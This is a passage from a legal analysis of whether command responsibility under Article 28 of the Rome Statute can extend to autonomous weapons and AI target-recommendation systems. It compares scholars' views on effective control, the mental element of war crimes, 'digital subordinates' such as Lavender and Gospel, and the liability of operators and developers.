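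Buchan and Tsagourias have the stronger case under the Rome Statute. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute required superiors to "punish the perpetrators", and a drone is hard to punish, but Article 28 uses the word "repress". It also requires the commander to submit "the matter" to the authorities, and investigators who receive a report on a faulty drone may find a person to blame. In any case, the courts define effective control as the ability to prevent crimes *or* repress them, so the ability to prevent them should be enough. Jain can give the same answer because, according to Danaher, Jain also treats preventing and punishing as alternatives. The dispute about whether reprogramming counts as repression concerns only Buchan and Tsagourias.

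### Can there be a crime without a guilty mind?

A superior is liable for subordinates' crimes, and most war crimes have a mental element. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians, for example, requires the attacker to direct the attack at them intentionally. Spadaro argues that a machine cannot form an intention in the relevant sense, so it cannot commit the underlying crime. On this view, command responsibility would not apply even if a court accepted the machine as a subordinate.

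Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that an autonomous weapon may satisfy the mental element after all, because its sensors can make it aware of its circumstances and its programming can make the result of an attack virtually certain. But they prefer to argue that the physical element is enough. On this view, a weapon that directly targets a civilian network has done the wrongful act, and the commander must respond regardless of what, if anything, the weapon intended.

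They point out that commanders must act before a crime is complete and need not know which subordinates are responsible. They also argue that a commander is liable for failing to stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians, even if the soldier has an excuse. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

The argument from unidentified perpetrators is weak. A court that does not know which soldiers shot a row of prisoners can still infer that whoever did it meant to kill them. Relying on the physical element alone is also a problem, because the rule would be hard to limit to machines. A gunner who honestly mistakes tractors for trucks performs the same physical act as one who kills farmers on purpose. If that act alone counted as an underlying crime, his commander could become a war criminal for carelessly failing to prevent an honest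 mistake. Some people would welcome that result, but it would greatly expand command responsibility in human armies too.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias follow a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment that treats command responsibility as responsibility for the commander's own neglect of duty. If that is right, the subordinate's state of mind matters less. But on the prevailing view the commander is responsible for the subordinate's crime itself, which makes it difficult to convict the commander if no subordinate committed a crime.

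The same objection applies to Jain's argument. She writes in her published summary that an AWS arguably lacks the capacity to act in a way that deserves criminal liability. The objection is most damaging for emergent autonomy, where the machine has no reasons of its own. A strongly autonomous machine has such reasons by definition, and the aircraft in Sparrow's example attacks surrendering soldiers deliberately. Spadaro could say that no such machine exists, or that intention without blameworthiness is not enough, but she cannot simply assume that this machine intends nothing.

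### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply command responsibility to systems that recommend targets to people. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Lavender scores people by how closely they resemble known militants, and Gospel identifies buildings to attack. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because people approve the strikes, but Scharf and Bazzy still want courts to treat such systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to "train" them through careful design and testing, monitor them, and be ready to override them.

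They avoid the problem of punishing a machine by disciplining the people behind it. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the system, each with authority over a different part of its use. Buchan and Tsagourias reject most of this. In their view, developers and manufacturers lack effective control, although in exceptional cases a programmer might share it with the officer in charge. Their position is easier to reconcile with Article 28, because a developer who wrote the software years earlier usually has no power to stop a particular strike.

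The objection about the underlying crime is also harder for Scharf and Bazzy to answer than for Jain, because they accept that the systems they discuss have no agency or intent. It is unclear what the idea of a digital subordinate adds in these cases. If an analyst approves a strike that he knows will hit a family home with no military target in it, the commander already has a human subordinate who has committed a crime.

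### Crimes by the people who use the weapon

Spadaro accepts command responsibility where an operator, programmer or developer commits a war crime by means of an AWS. A superior who knew or should have known about the crime and failed to act can be liable in the ordinary way, and the law does not have to treat the weapon as a soldier.

Suppose an operator discovers that a drone attacks ambulances and sends it over a hospital road because he wants it to attack them. His major hears about the plan and does nothing. The operator has committed a war crime with the required intent, and the major is liable for failing to prevent it. If the major learns of it only afterwards, she must still discipline the operator or report him. Prosecuting developers would be harder, partly because a prosecutor would have to link their work to both the armed conflict and the particular attack.

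Usually no one is criminally responsible for a weapon's first unexpected malfunction, but Spadaro argues that it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. After that, the superior may have to require reports of the weapon's attacks, have it reprogrammed, or take it out of service until it is reprogrammed.

But even when the operator is on notice, the next attack is not always a crime. Under the ICC's interpretation of Article 30, he must be virtually certain of the result. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that the drone will hit an ambulance, and hopes it will not, he probably lacks the mental element unless the particular crime requires less. The major is then not liable either, even if she was careless, because her subordinate committed no crime. Article 28 sets a lower standard of knowledge, but it applies only to her and does not make up for the operator's lack of intent.

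Spadaro would therefore prefer that a person control each weapon closely enough to be directly responsible for what it does. In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed that states should keep such weapons within "a responsible chain of command and control", and in 2026 *Law at the Speed of AI* described the states' position in much the same terms. That wording does not settle whether a machine can be a subordinate, or when a commander is criminally liable for what it does.
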